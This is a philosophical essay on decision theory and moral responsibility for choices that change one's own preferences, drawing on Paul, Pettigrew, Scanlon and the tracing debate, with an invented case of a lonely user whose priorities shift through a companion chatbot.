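# Moral responsibility for self-altering choices and AI influence on preferences

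## Choices that change the chooser

A self-altering choice is one that changes, or can be expected to change, the chooser's own later preferences or values. Having a child is a standard example. A person who cared little for family life may, soon after a birth, care about it more than anything else. Taking an addictive drug, emigrating or joining a political movement can have the same kind of effect, as can opening a social media app, on a very small scale. Decision theorists study such choices because their usual advice, to choose what one most prefers, gives no clear answer when one's preferences depend on the choice. Moral philosophers ask who is responsible for what the changed person goes on to do. Conversational AI systems now raise both problems too, since people turn to them for company as well as information and may come away wanting different things.

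Writers often use "earlier self" and "later self" as shorthand for one person before and after a change. The philosopher Pettigrew goes further in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* and treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. This is a substantive theory and needs its own defence. Using the shorthand does not commit a writer to it, or imply that someone who makes a promise and then changes is two people.

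### Preferences, values and second-order preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, in which someone prefers X to Y. "Subjective" means only that the ranking belongs to a particular person or group. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli describe the comparison in terms of wanting. A person strictly prefers hiking to watching a film if they want to hike more, and is indifferent if they want both equally. They also take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, whereas a long tradition in economics treated talk of preference as a summary of behaviour. For questions of responsibility, the mental reading seems better, because a record of behaviour might show that somebody spends every evening at the poker table, but it would not distinguish a person who has come to love poker from one who hates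 it and keeps going back.

In ordinary speech, values are broader and steadier than single preferences. Someone who values family life will favour it in many comparisons, while switching brands of mustard changes almost none of a person's other preferences. Many philosophers ignore the difference when it doesn't affect their argument. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) uses "preference", "value", "desire" and "want" interchangeably.

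A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. A smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining, but would rather not have that preference, has one. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper made the idea central to debates about free will, also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. Notes for a Pomona College course explain this with his example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients better, but does not want to act on it. A smoker who wants to quit, by contrast, wants the desire to abstain to determine what they do. Philosophers say that a person endorses a preference when, on reflection, they approve of having it. Endorsement may not provide a fixed standard for judging a changed preference, because, as Pettigrew observes, second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. For example, a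 person who is glad to put friends ahead of children may, after adopting a child, be just as glad to have the opposite priorities.

Some apparent changes in preference are only changes in information. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities, and then stops believing that fluoride prevents them, will probably buy something else but still want healthy teeth just as much. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that far more behaviour works this way than it seems, and that stable preferences plus changes in prices and income could explain even addiction, habit and the effects of marketing. If they were right, a company that seemed to change what people want would have changed only what they knew or could afford, and the moral question would be only about honesty and prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt them. Behaviour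 shifts with hormones, blood sugar and age. People report that their wants have changed, not just their beliefs, and self-restraint makes little sense unless a person can plan for wants that will differ from today's. These reasons don't refute Stigler and Becker outright, because a theorist can nearly always posit a deeper preference that stayed the same. But the theorist then has to say what that preference is, which is hard to do for new parents or new converts.

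### How preferences change

Pettigrew sorts changes in values by speed, duration and cause. A serious diagnosis is an outside event that can change a person's values abruptly and lastingly. Becoming a parent can change them just as abruptly, but as a result of the person's own choice. Someone who values self-direction and joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always absorb their colleagues' more conformist values, will change slowly. Some people drift from the political left to the right over decades, or the other way, with no particular cause.

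In Pettigrew's example of a short-lived preference change, a person at work at one o'clock ranks five minutes on social media first, no time on it second and thirty minutes last. Once the person logs on, the ranking becomes thirty minutes, then five, then none. The original ranking returns after the person logs off. Most people side with the one o'clock ranking and treat the other as a lapse. They are much less sure about the parent, because the parent's new preferences last and the parent does not later disown them.

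The speed of a change also matters, because a person who changes gradually has many chances to stop but no obvious moment to do so.

Many self-altering choices involve both a person's own choice and outside causes. The police recruit chose to join, but colleagues and the daily work changed the recruit. In such cases, a person picks a setting, and other people, or a product that other people designed, then change them. Much of the debate is about whether the change is better described as something the person chose or something others did to them.

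Responsibility also depends on what the chooser expected. Some people intend the change. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories his dealership sells so that he can sell more of them. After he is laid off, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, and he turns the extras down because he remembers how he came to like them. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine, which suggests that deliberately changing one's own desires is harder than it sounds. Other people foresee a change without aiming at it, like the recruit who only wants the salary. Still others do not foresee the change, though some of them could have. A first-time heroin user who never thought about addiction could reasonably have known better, unlike a patient whose prescription has a side effect that no doctor had recorded.

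### What responsibility requires

"Responsible" has several meanings that are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from mere causation and from duty. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion caused it, but may have had no reason to expect it. A duty is something owed, such as a rich country's "responsibility" to help a poor one. Moral responsibility here means a relation between people and what they have done, such that others may properly hold them to account for it.

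Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition is that the person had suitable control over what they did. The epistemic condition is that they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, what might follow.

Force and coercion are the most obvious ways to lose control. On a widely discussed account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have control when they guide an action through a psychological process that is their own and responds to reasons. A person under hypnosis would act the same way whatever reasons there were. The responsiveness need not be perfect, but it has to form an understandable pattern, so that someone who accepts one reason as enough to stop would also accept a stronger one. For a strong new want, asking whether the person still responds to reasons is a more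 useful test than asking how strong the want is. A new father may feel an overwhelming pull towards his child and still leave the room when the kitchen smoke alarm sounds.

Showing that something outside a person changed their preferences is not enough to excuse them for acting on those preferences. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, considers someone whose state of mind was produced a few minutes ago by electrical stimulation of the nerves. Few would blame that person for acting on it. But everybody's state of mind has outside causes, upbringing among them, so if such causes were enough to excuse, they would excuse everyone for everything. Some sceptics about free will accept that result. Scanlon instead argues that the special cases differ because the person has lost the capacity to reflect critically on their reasons and to have that reflection make a difference to what they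 do.

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses a case in which John presses a button on a wall, starting a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Whether John is to blame seems to depend on whether he knew what the button did, whether he knew that pressing it was wrong (or at least saw the features that made it wrong), whether he foresaw what might result, and perhaps whether he believed he could do something else instead. Philosophers dispute nearly every item. Some hold that John must have had a broken arm in mind, while others think it is enough that he expected somebody to get hurt. Many would require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The same disputes apply to self-altering choices, where people often know that something will change them but not how.

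Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If John thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, he may be blameworthy for the injury because he is blameworthy for not knowing. Responsibility is derivative if it comes wholly from responsibility for something else, and direct if it is at least partly independent. Tracing means explaining a person's responsibility for a later act by an earlier act that they controlled and whose results were foreseeable.

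### Blame, repair and cost

Calling someone responsible can mean that they are blameworthy or that they owe repair. Someone is blameworthy if resentment or moral criticism of them would be fitting. Someone who owes repair should do something to make amends, such as apologize, replace what was lost or try again to keep their word. The two often go together, but a driver who swerves to miss a child and flattens a stranger's fence has done nothing blameworthy, and most people would still expect an offer to fix the fence. Scanlon allows for this distinction at the outset by noting that a choice can affect both how others appraise the person who made it and what rights and obligations everyone has afterwards.

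Bearing the loss that results from a choice is different again, and Scanlon's main example is about that. Town officials must dig up hazardous waste near people's homes. They fence the site, put up signs, and send warnings by post, radio and sound truck. One man never hears about it and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings, becomes curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. If both come home with damaged lungs, Scanlon thinks neither has a complaint against the town, but for different reasons. The officials did enough for the man, since there is a limit to what they must do. On a familiar and powerful way of thinking, the woman gave up her complaint by choosing to go. She must bear a loss that might otherwise have fallen to the town, even if she wronged nobody else.

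Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, adds that even if the woman has no complaint about being injured, she may still have a claim to medical treatment, so her choice does not by itself settle who pays the hospital. Stemplowska also doubts that the woman lacks a complaint. If the officials could have predicted that certain people would ignore a warning, or that the warning would itself draw them to the fence, then issuing it did not protect those people, just as telling a two-year-old that a biscuit is poisoned does not protect the child. The objection is strong where the prediction is easy. It is weaker for an adult whom nobody had reason to single out, and there it has to rely on the claim that warnings can prompt the behaviour they warn against.

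### Noor's case and three questions

The discussion uses one invented case throughout. Noor, an adult, has moved to a new city and is lonely. To practise conversation, Noor subscribes to a companion chatbot, a program that a company sells as a source of friendship or intimacy. Eight months later, Noor prefers the chatbot's company to that of friends and, on reflection, approves of this preference. Noor then breaks a serious promise to a sister in order to stay with the chatbot.

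In Pettigrew's terms, the change was gradual and resulted from Noor's own choice, though the company's product contributed heavily to it. Nobody can yet say whether the change will last. Noor wanted better conversation and did not set out to rank companions differently. Whether Noor foresaw the change, or should have, depends on facts about the product and about what Noor knew at the start, which could support either answer.

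People who argue about such a case tend to slide between three questions.

Whether Noor's choice was rational depends on whether subscribing made sense at the time, given what Noor then wanted and could find out. The same question perhaps applies to each renewal. It also matters whether the preferences Noor would later have should have counted in the decision. L. A. Paul's theory of transformative experience is relevant here, because it holds that some experiences teach people what they could not have known otherwise and also change their core preferences. The sister has little bearing on whether the choice was rational, since how sensible a choice is for the chooser doesn't determine whether it leads to a wrong against someone else.

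The question of whether Noor is responsible for what followed centres on the broken promise. To answer it, we need to know whether Noor had suitable control on the day and understood what breaking the promise would mean. If either was missing, we need to consider whether an earlier decision of Noor's makes up for the lack. We also need to specify the kind of responsibility involved. Noor's sister might be entitled to resent Noor, or to an apology and some effort to put things right, or to both. A further question is whether the friendships Noor let go are simply Noor's own loss.

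Whether Noor is responsible for the choice does not settle whether it excuses the company, because that second question is about the company's conduct. A swindler is still a swindler even if the investor carelessly ignored every warning sign. Scanlon's lectures help explain why the two questions are separate. To blame a person is to infer something about that person's will from what they did. To say that a choice makes an outcome legitimate is to say that others had put the chooser in a good enough position to choose, with decent information and tolerable alternatives. Scanlon also notes that people easily overlook these background conditions, because the choice comes last and gets the attention. In Noor's case, the question is whether agreeing to use the chatbot means that the company did Noor no wrong by changing what Noor wants. The claim that it does is the consent defence, and its strength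 depends on what valid consent requires and on what the company knew, disclosed and designed for during those eight months.

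## Deciding when the choice will change what you want

Whether it made sense for Noor to subscribe is a question for decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. On the standard account, a person lists the possible outcomes of each available act, gives each outcome one number for how good it would be and another for how likely it is, multiplies the two and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected value, and the rational choice is the act with the highest expected value. This works well enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but L. A. Paul thinks it fails for many of life's largest decisions, at least as people usually try to make them.

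### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, describes a couple who could have a child and are wondering whether to. They do what guides for prospective parents recommend: they imagine life with a child, compare it with life without one, and choose whichever seems better. Paul's case against this procedure rests on four claims:

1. A rational chooser must be able to give each relevant outcome a value, at least roughly, and must have grounds for it.
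2. For someone choosing in this way, the value of having a child depends largely on what it is like to have one.
3. Nobody can know what that is like before having a first child.
4. Having a child may replace the core preferences by which the parent would judge the result.

If the value of parenthood depends on what it is like, and the couple can't know what it is like, then they have no grounds for any value they give it. So they cannot rationally choose either to have a child or to stay childless on this basis. The choice matters even more because it may change their preferences, which means they are also choosing who to become.

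Paul uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show how deep the ignorance goes. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything that science can teach about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul adds that before leaving, Mary could not have known whether red would delight or terrify her, or how strongly. An experience is "epistemically transformative" if it teaches someone something they could learn only by having it. Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time does this without changing the taster's life. Having a child is usually "personally transformative" as well, because it changes the parent's core preferences.

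Not knowing how likely outcomes are is a milder problem than not knowing their value, because decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. "Maximin" tells people to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and "maximax" the act whose best outcome is best. In Paul's example, a diner in a Midwestern restaurant who has eaten both good and rubbery seafood can use maximin to pick the steak over the seafood. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't use either rule, since both require values for the outcomes. Guessing those values doesn't help, because even a correct guess has no evidence behind it.

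The couple could consult the research on parents' happiness instead of relying on imagination. Paul found that research mixed, but much of it suggested that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with life. If she relied on that research, someone who has always thought a child would make her happy would have to stay childless because of an average. Paul finds this bizarre, and thinks people facing this choice must either ignore their own feelings or fail to choose rationally.

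The argument applies only to choices made by imagining what the outcome will be like. *Choosing to be changed* takes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in which a queen has a good reason to have a child because she needs an heir. Paul accepts that people can choose rationally on such grounds.

### Can people know enough beforehand?

Many critics think prospective parents know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several versions of this objection. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy makes a similar argument about babysitting and raising a cat. Sharadin points to the parts of parenthood that anybody can describe, such as losing sleep and running short of money, which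 many graduate students have already experienced.

Paul replies to Harman that a person with experience that close already went through the transformation while raising the sibling. This is consistent, but it narrows her argument considerably. If what counts as transformative depends on each person's past, the argument no longer covers parenthood as such, only first-time parents who have had no similar enough experience. Nobody has shown how many such parents there are. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, suspects that experiences meeting Paul's strict definition are very rare. The best examples are probably new senses, such as the hearing a cochlear implant could give someone deaf from birth.

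Kind, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening of babysitting, so someone with a good imagination can scale up from one to the other. Arpaly has a lower opinion of the imagination and says that people go wrong because the decisive details never occur to them. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank hot coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. On either view, a person could in principle reduce this ignorance. That may make little difference to a couple who must decide next month whether to have a child, but it matters more for responsibility, since people can be at fault for ignorance that they could have reduced and never tried to.

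Another objection accepts that nobody can know beforehand what the experience is like, but denies that this prevents people from knowing its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though no one can describe it. It seems perfectly rational to look. Paul replies that someone who looks for this reason isn't choosing based on what the experience is like, and that people need to supply the values themselves for a life-shaping choice to be authentically theirs. Paul (2019) similarly argues that being told motherhood will make you happier doesn't tell you what being a mother will be like. The critics can agree with that and still ask why a person needs to know it to choose well.

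In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) shows how someone could decide whether to become a parent without knowing how they will value it. He supposes that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3, and 30% at −12. Someone with no better evidence can treat these shares as the chances that they will react the same way. Parenthood then has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8, slightly worse than an alternative valued at zero. Paul thinks that people who chose this way would be alienated from their own decision, much like people who let the majority settle their moral views. Pettigrew replies that other parents' reactions are evidence of how the chooser will react, whereas other people's moral views are not evidence of what the chooser thinks is right.

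Pettigrew seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, though the evidence may still be poor. The philosopher Sarah Moss stresses that people often don't know which group's statistics apply to them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who hasn't decided about the epidural does not know that their chance is a half. Pettigrew points out that a doctor choosing a treatment that worked in 98% of trial cases is in the same position, so if Moss is right, the problem is not limited to transformative experience.

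Noor was in a much better position than Mary. Noor had presumably exchanged messages with people for years and could have read what other subscribers said about the product. But Noor could not easily have judged beforehand how good life would be after coming to rank companions differently.

### Choosing when the preferences themselves will change

Knowing everything about the future would not solve this last problem. Pettigrew describes a woman called Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel she has had in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and the novel will meet her current standards but not the higher ones, so she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Cheragh knows all this, but the advice to do what she will later be glad of doesn't help her, because she will regret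 either choice.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work preceded Paul's, used the term "big decisions" for irreversible choices that transform a person's core beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought that people can't rationally optimize when choosing between whole sets of values, because they would have to appeal to values to do it. Instead, they simply pick, as a shopper picks one of several identical cans of soup. They can still proceed reasonably by making the change more gradual and keeping a way back. A couple might live together before marrying, for example.

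Paul's own solution is that a person who can't know what parenthood will be like may still know whether they want to find out who they would become, and can rationally choose on that basis. Paul calls this choosing for "revelation". Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, explains that the discovery has to be worth something to the chooser whether the experience turns out well or badly. That is a demanding condition for curiosity to meet, and curiosity also seems a poor reason for having a child, since the child plays no part in it. Agnes Callard adds that a wish for discovery gives people no basis for preferring one discovery to another, so it doesn't help someone deciding between the priesthood and the army.

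*Choosing to be changed* suggests relying instead on values the chooser already holds. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't imagine what it would be like, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a reason to go that doesn't depend on how it will feel. The proposal deals well with not knowing what an experience will be like, but less well with changing preferences, because Julia's time in Syria may change the values that gave her a reason to go.

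Callard's alternative is aspiration. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur has only a dim idea of what there is to appreciate, but can sensibly start tasting. Callard calls the reasons for doing so "proleptic", meaning they are provisional and aim at a good the person does not yet fully grasp. She also thinks parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, because the decision usually comes partway through a long period of thinking and learning about it. In Noor's case, practising conversation could count as aspiring to be better company. But Noor never aspired to prefer a chatbot to friends, so on Callard's account the reasons for starting were not reasons to acquire that preference.

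Chang distinguishes between being transformed by something that follows from a choice and being transformed by the choice itself. Mike May, who regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness, was changed by what came after his operation. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up wealth to volunteer in a war zone may change in the act of deciding. Chang thinks that standard theories of rational choice can handle cases like May's. Cases like the surgeon's are harder for them, because a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Without limits on this power, people could justify anything by choosing it, including jumping off a cliff. Chang therefore restricts it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies only when a person's other reasons leave the matter open. Noor's signing up to practise small talk doesn't seem to be a commitment of this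 kind, since whatever changed Noor came afterwards.

### Averaging over earlier and later selves

Unlike these accounts, Pettigrew's includes a rule for how much the later preferences should count. He proposes that a chooser value each outcome at a weighted average of the values their past, present and future selves give it. The rule is easy to work through if past selves get no weight.

Suppose Noor's life before the chatbot is worth 8 to every self who stays unchanged. Her present self values changing at 3, and her changed self would value it at 9. Let *w* be the weight on the present self, so that the changed self gets 1 − *w*. Staying is worth 8 whatever the weights are. Changing is worth 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 6*w*. Noor should change only if this exceeds 8, which requires *w* to be less than 1/6.

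If an outside party can raise the changed self's 9 to 13, changing is worth 13 − 10*w* and has the higher value whenever *w* is less than 1/2.

| Weight on the present self | Staying | Changing, if the changed self values it at 9 | Changing, if the changed self values it at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

At a weight of 0.4, the advice flips from staying to changing, although the present self's desires and the weights are unchanged. This is a serious weakness when somebody profits from the change. The values in Pettigrew's theory measure how strongly a person desires something, and he suggests estimating them from the risks they would take to get it. A company could raise the figure to 13 by improving its service, or by making users desperate not to lose it. The formula gives the same result either way, and the "as judged by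 themselves" test has a similar problem. Pettigrew could fairly answer that the rule is advice for choosers and doesn't license anyone to tamper with the figures, but a chooser who follows it would still be easy to steer.

The result also depends heavily on the weight given to each self. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew argues that people owe something like a moral duty to their other selves. Future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may get some if they made sacrifices. He admits that this allows a wide range of weights, and with the figures above, weights within that range can produce either answer.

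In a 2022 reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Paul objects that the method treats a person's future self as a third party. Someone deciding whether to become a parent wants to know whether to live that life, not how to divide something with a stranger. The force of this objection depends on what would replace the average. Anyone who thinks future preferences matter has to weigh them against present ones somehow, and Paul doesn't explain how in this objection.

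Paul also doubts that the numbers belong on one scale. Averaging the 3 and the 9 is as meaningless as averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one, unless both values use the same zero and the same unit. If the changed self's 9 were a 7 on the present self's scale, changing would come out worse at every weight. Pettigrew rejects the simple remedy of scoring each self's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes the zero point and raises the scores of everything above it, so the method absurdly implies that a lemon ice cream is now worth more to him.

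Pettigrew's own remedy is to compare differences in how much the two selves value things. Noor might judge that the increase in the appeal of a life built around the chatbot equals the strength of Noor's earlier preference for one kind of life over another. Two suitable comparisons are enough to put both selves on one scale. People seem able to make such judgements, at least roughly. But they make them by looking back after the change, so someone deciding beforehand can only forecast them.

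The level of detail in the description of an outcome can also change the answer. In another of Pettigrew's examples, he is considering adopting a girl called Sophie. As he finds out whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, he will come to care a great deal about which she is. Adoption beats remaining childless by 2 to 1 if he describes the outcome simply as adopting Sophie, but it is worth 0 and loses if he also specifies her temperament. He concludes that the description must include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. This requirement is hard to meet for someone who can't picture the change they are about to undergo.

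### Answering for the choice

Even if Paul is right that no couple has ever rationally chosen parenthood by imagining it, a father who neglects his baby can't excuse himself by saying that his decision to have one failed the standards of decision theory. He could have said no, and he had reasons on both sides that he could understand and act on. The control condition asks for roughly that much, without requiring that he could calculate an expected value. Ullmann-Margalit even claimed that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. But people can be responsible even for arbitrary choices, as a man is when he tosses a coin to decide whether to keep a promise and then breaks it.

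Failing to meet a standard of rationality also does not make a person blameworthy. By the argument above, when people grieve because they cannot have children, their grief is not a rational response to losing an experience whose value they could not know, but Paul denies that this makes their grief wrong or blameworthy.

The epistemic condition requires a different kind of knowledge from the kind Paul says is missing. The father did not know what it would be like to love his child, but he knew that babies need feeding at night. Noor could not have known what it would be like to prefer a chatbot's company, but could perhaps have foreseen having less time for a sister. If so, the novelty of the experience does not excuse the broken promise. It would be a better excuse if the change had come without warning, or if the harm had resulted from an aspect of the new preferences that nobody in Noor's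 position could have predicted.

A person's part in making their own values may matter too. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a right not to undergo transformative experiences because self-authorship, a person's own share in shaping who they are, is important. Silver notes that some philosophers also think a person must have a history of self-authorship to be morally responsible at all. A single large decision is at least easy to identify as part of that history.

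Noor never made such a choice. Ullmann-Margalit used the word "drifting" for going through a momentous change without ever facing it as a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or, later, dinner together. Yet decades later, the two people share a life they could not have imagined beforehand. The entry raises the question of whether each step might be rational even if making the whole change at once could not be.

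It seems that a person can make a series of reasonable choices that lead to a result they would have refused at the start. Suppose that in each month of Noor's subscription, Noor moves two more evenings from friends to the chatbot, and each time thinks the chatbot is worth the two evenings. After eight months, sixteen evenings a month have moved. Noor would have refused that exchange if someone had offered it at the start. Yet Noor never chose badly by the preferences of the month, because the earlier steps had already changed the preferences Noor used to judge the later ones. Callard's wine taster also proceeds by small steps, but has at least a dim idea of where they are meant to lead, and can notice if they are leading somewhere else.

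This makes it hard to say which of Noor's choices to examine. In the first month, Noor still had the old preferences and would have been a good judge of the whole change, but had little evidence that it was coming. By the sixth month, unanswered messages and empty weekends made the change plain, but Noor minded them less and so had less motive to act. By contrast, someone making one large decision can weigh the best available evidence while still holding the old preferences, and a friend or a sister knows when to object.

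Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take big decisions in small steps assumes that people will still be willing to turn back after the first few. This is often true of a trial marriage, because the couple know it is a trial and know when they mean to decide. It is less likely with a product that changes what its users want. Noor could have cancelled in any of the eight months, but wanted to less each month. Users are more likely to turn back if they foresee the change and commit in advance, for instance to a limit on their use.

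## Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

Suppose that by the eighth month Noor could no longer resist the chatbot. Noor's ability to resist it in the first month might still matter. Aristotle makes a similar argument about bad character in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. An unjust man can't become just by wishing to, but he became unjust by doing unjust things when he could have refrained, so he is responsible for his character. Aristotle compares him to a man who has made himself ill by ignoring his doctors, and to someone who has thrown a stone and can't call it back.

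Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, finds the origin of tracing in this passage. Aristotle also says there that only an utterly senseless person could fail to know that people form their characters by what they repeatedly do. Modern philosophers have kept the general idea of tracing, but many doubt that people can foresee so clearly how their habits will shape them.

### The principle and the drunk driver

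The best-known modern version comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and Agule quotes it in *Resisting Tracing’s Siren Song* (2016). Set out as conditions, it says that a person is responsible for a later act, even without control over it at the time, if:

1. the person controlled something they did earlier;
2. that earlier act led to the loss of control and, through it, to the later act; and
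3. at the earlier time, the person knew or should have known that this would or might happen.

In an example from Fischer and Tognazzini's *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), Dan gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. His reflexes are so poor that he has no control over what happens at that moment. He is still responsible for hitting the pedestrian because three conditions hold: he controlled whether he got drunk, his drinking led to the accident, and everybody knows, or should know, that heavy drinking makes people dangerous drivers. *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) contrasts this kind of driver with one whose iced tea somebody secretly spiked. That driver is just as impaired but had no reason to expect it, so the third condition fails and few people would blame him.

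Real cases are less clear-cut. Agule cites Douglas Husak's point that alcohol often impairs people's ability to reason but rarely destroys it. If so, most drunk drivers are partly responsible for their driving even without tracing. Khoury points out that it is hard to choose which moment to trace back to. The driver has full control at the first drink, when an accident is hard to foresee, but less control by the fifth, when an accident is much easier to foresee. Tracing requires a moment when the person has enough control and enough foresight, which may be harder to find for a habit that takes years to form than for an evening's drinking.

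### Jeff the Jerk

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that in many cases there is no such moment. In his best-known example, Jeff is a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees rudely, without considering their feelings. Jeff has been like this since he was 15, when he noticed that the boys at his school who did well with girls were mostly jerks. He worried that his friends would laugh at him if he only pretended to be one, so after some thought he decided to become a jerk, and he managed it in less than a school year. His parents put his rudeness down to his age, and he became popular with girls, though a growth spurt may have helped. He therefore had little reason to stop, but at a different school someone might have talked him out of it.

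Most people would blame Jeff for how he treats the employees, but Vargas supposes that Jeff is by now too insensitive to meet the control condition. His responsibility must then come from some earlier time, most obviously his decision at 15. Yet a 15-year-old who wants a girlfriend can hardly foresee how, in middle age, he will dismiss people from a company he has never heard of.

Vargas concludes that we have to give something up. We could abandon or revise tracing, but then we would need another way to explain why the drunk driver is to blame and the driver with the spiked tea is not. We could loosen the epistemic condition, at the risk of blaming people for things they could not have foreseen. Or we could accept that people are responsible less often than we think, which would excuse much of the bad behaviour that comes from old habits.

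Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, notes that the problem affects almost everyone in the free will debate, because philosophers who agree on little else rely on tracing. Timpe also quotes Peter van Inwagen, who called the question of what makes a consequence foreseeable in the relevant sense "dismally difficult". The dispute over Jeff is largely about that question.

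### How much Jeff had to foresee

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff's case needs tracing. He acts without reflecting, but people can act out of habit and still respond to reasons. We usually assume that even a complete jerk could behave better, which is why we blame jerks. They make a similar point about another of Vargas's characters, Britney, who accepts a dancer's proposal because an earlier failed wedding left her strongly disposed to accept. She has an excuse if the disposition was irresistible and is directly responsible for saying yes if it wasn't, so there is nothing for tracing to explain in either case. This is a good reply to many supposed tracing cases, since it is easy to describe a strong habit as a compulsion.

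For the sake of argument, they then grant that Jeff has no control when he dismisses the employees. They describe what he does in three ways, from specific to general:

1. Jeff fires those particular employees of that company, on that exact day and in that exact manner.
2. Jeff at some time fires some employees of some company despicably, because of his jerky character.
3. Jeff at some time treats some people badly, because of his jerky character.

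No teenager could have foreseen the first. But Fischer and Tognazzini think that only the third had to be foreseeable, and that Jeff at 15 should have known that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Likewise, someone who chooses to get drunk can be responsible for what follows without foreseeing it "in all its florid particularity". Vargas had anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that the change makes no difference, because the cool behaviour included treating people badly, whatever Jeff called it.

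The reply depends on how generally the outcome may be described. Jeff could also have foreseen that he would one day do something regrettable, but he could have foreseen that just as easily if he had decided to become a monk. Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, therefore proposes that people are culpable for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it under the description for which others blame them. Jeff seems to owe the employees a personal apology for humiliating them, not just a general apology to anyone his manner may have hurt. But Tiffany argues that if he is to blame for wronging those particular people, he must have been able to foresee wronging them.

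Taken literally, this rule seems too strict. In one of Shabo's examples, Brett drives drunk, runs into the back of Carmen's car and gives her whiplash. Brett could have foreseen that he might injure someone, but not that he would injure Carmen. On Shabo's reading of Fischer and Tognazzini, Brett is to blame for injuring Carmen because hers was the particular injury that fit the general description he could foresee. That seems right, and Carmen would be justified in expecting an apology addressed to her. A reasonable rule might fall between the two positions by requiring a foreseeable description that includes whatever makes the later act wrong but is not so general that it fits almost any choice the person could have made.

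### People who never decided to change

Even if Fischer and Tognazzini are right about Jeff, their answer relies on his having made a decision. Shabo's character Greg the Greedy never makes one. Greg is insecure when he starts at a new school in seventh grade, and he slips into copying the sneers and snide remarks of the popular children. After college he drops the manner and models himself on the polished, distant managers at his first job. By then he can no longer care about people he considers beneath him, though nobody, including Greg, has noticed. When his company asks him which jobs to cut, he looks for every job that could go, for the chance of a slightly bigger bonus.

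Shabo lists twelve moments when Greg might have foreseen what he would become, from his first imitation of a classmate to his first months at work. None of them is a point at which Greg should have foreseen that he would impose serious hardship on others out of indifference. His classmates could easily have pictured him as an obnoxious adult, but not as one who would ruin people's livelihoods without a qualm.

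Shabo thinks Greg is to blame anyway, because responsibility can pass from one stage of a life to the next. At each stage, Greg had some idea that his behaviour hurt people and that he had reason to change. Ignoring this made him worse and less able to notice the next warning. In support, Shabo imagines a near-double of Greg who develops the same callousness but keeps just enough feeling to count as in control. We would say it was the double's own fault that he turned out this way. It would be odd if Greg escaped the same judgement only because he turned out worse.

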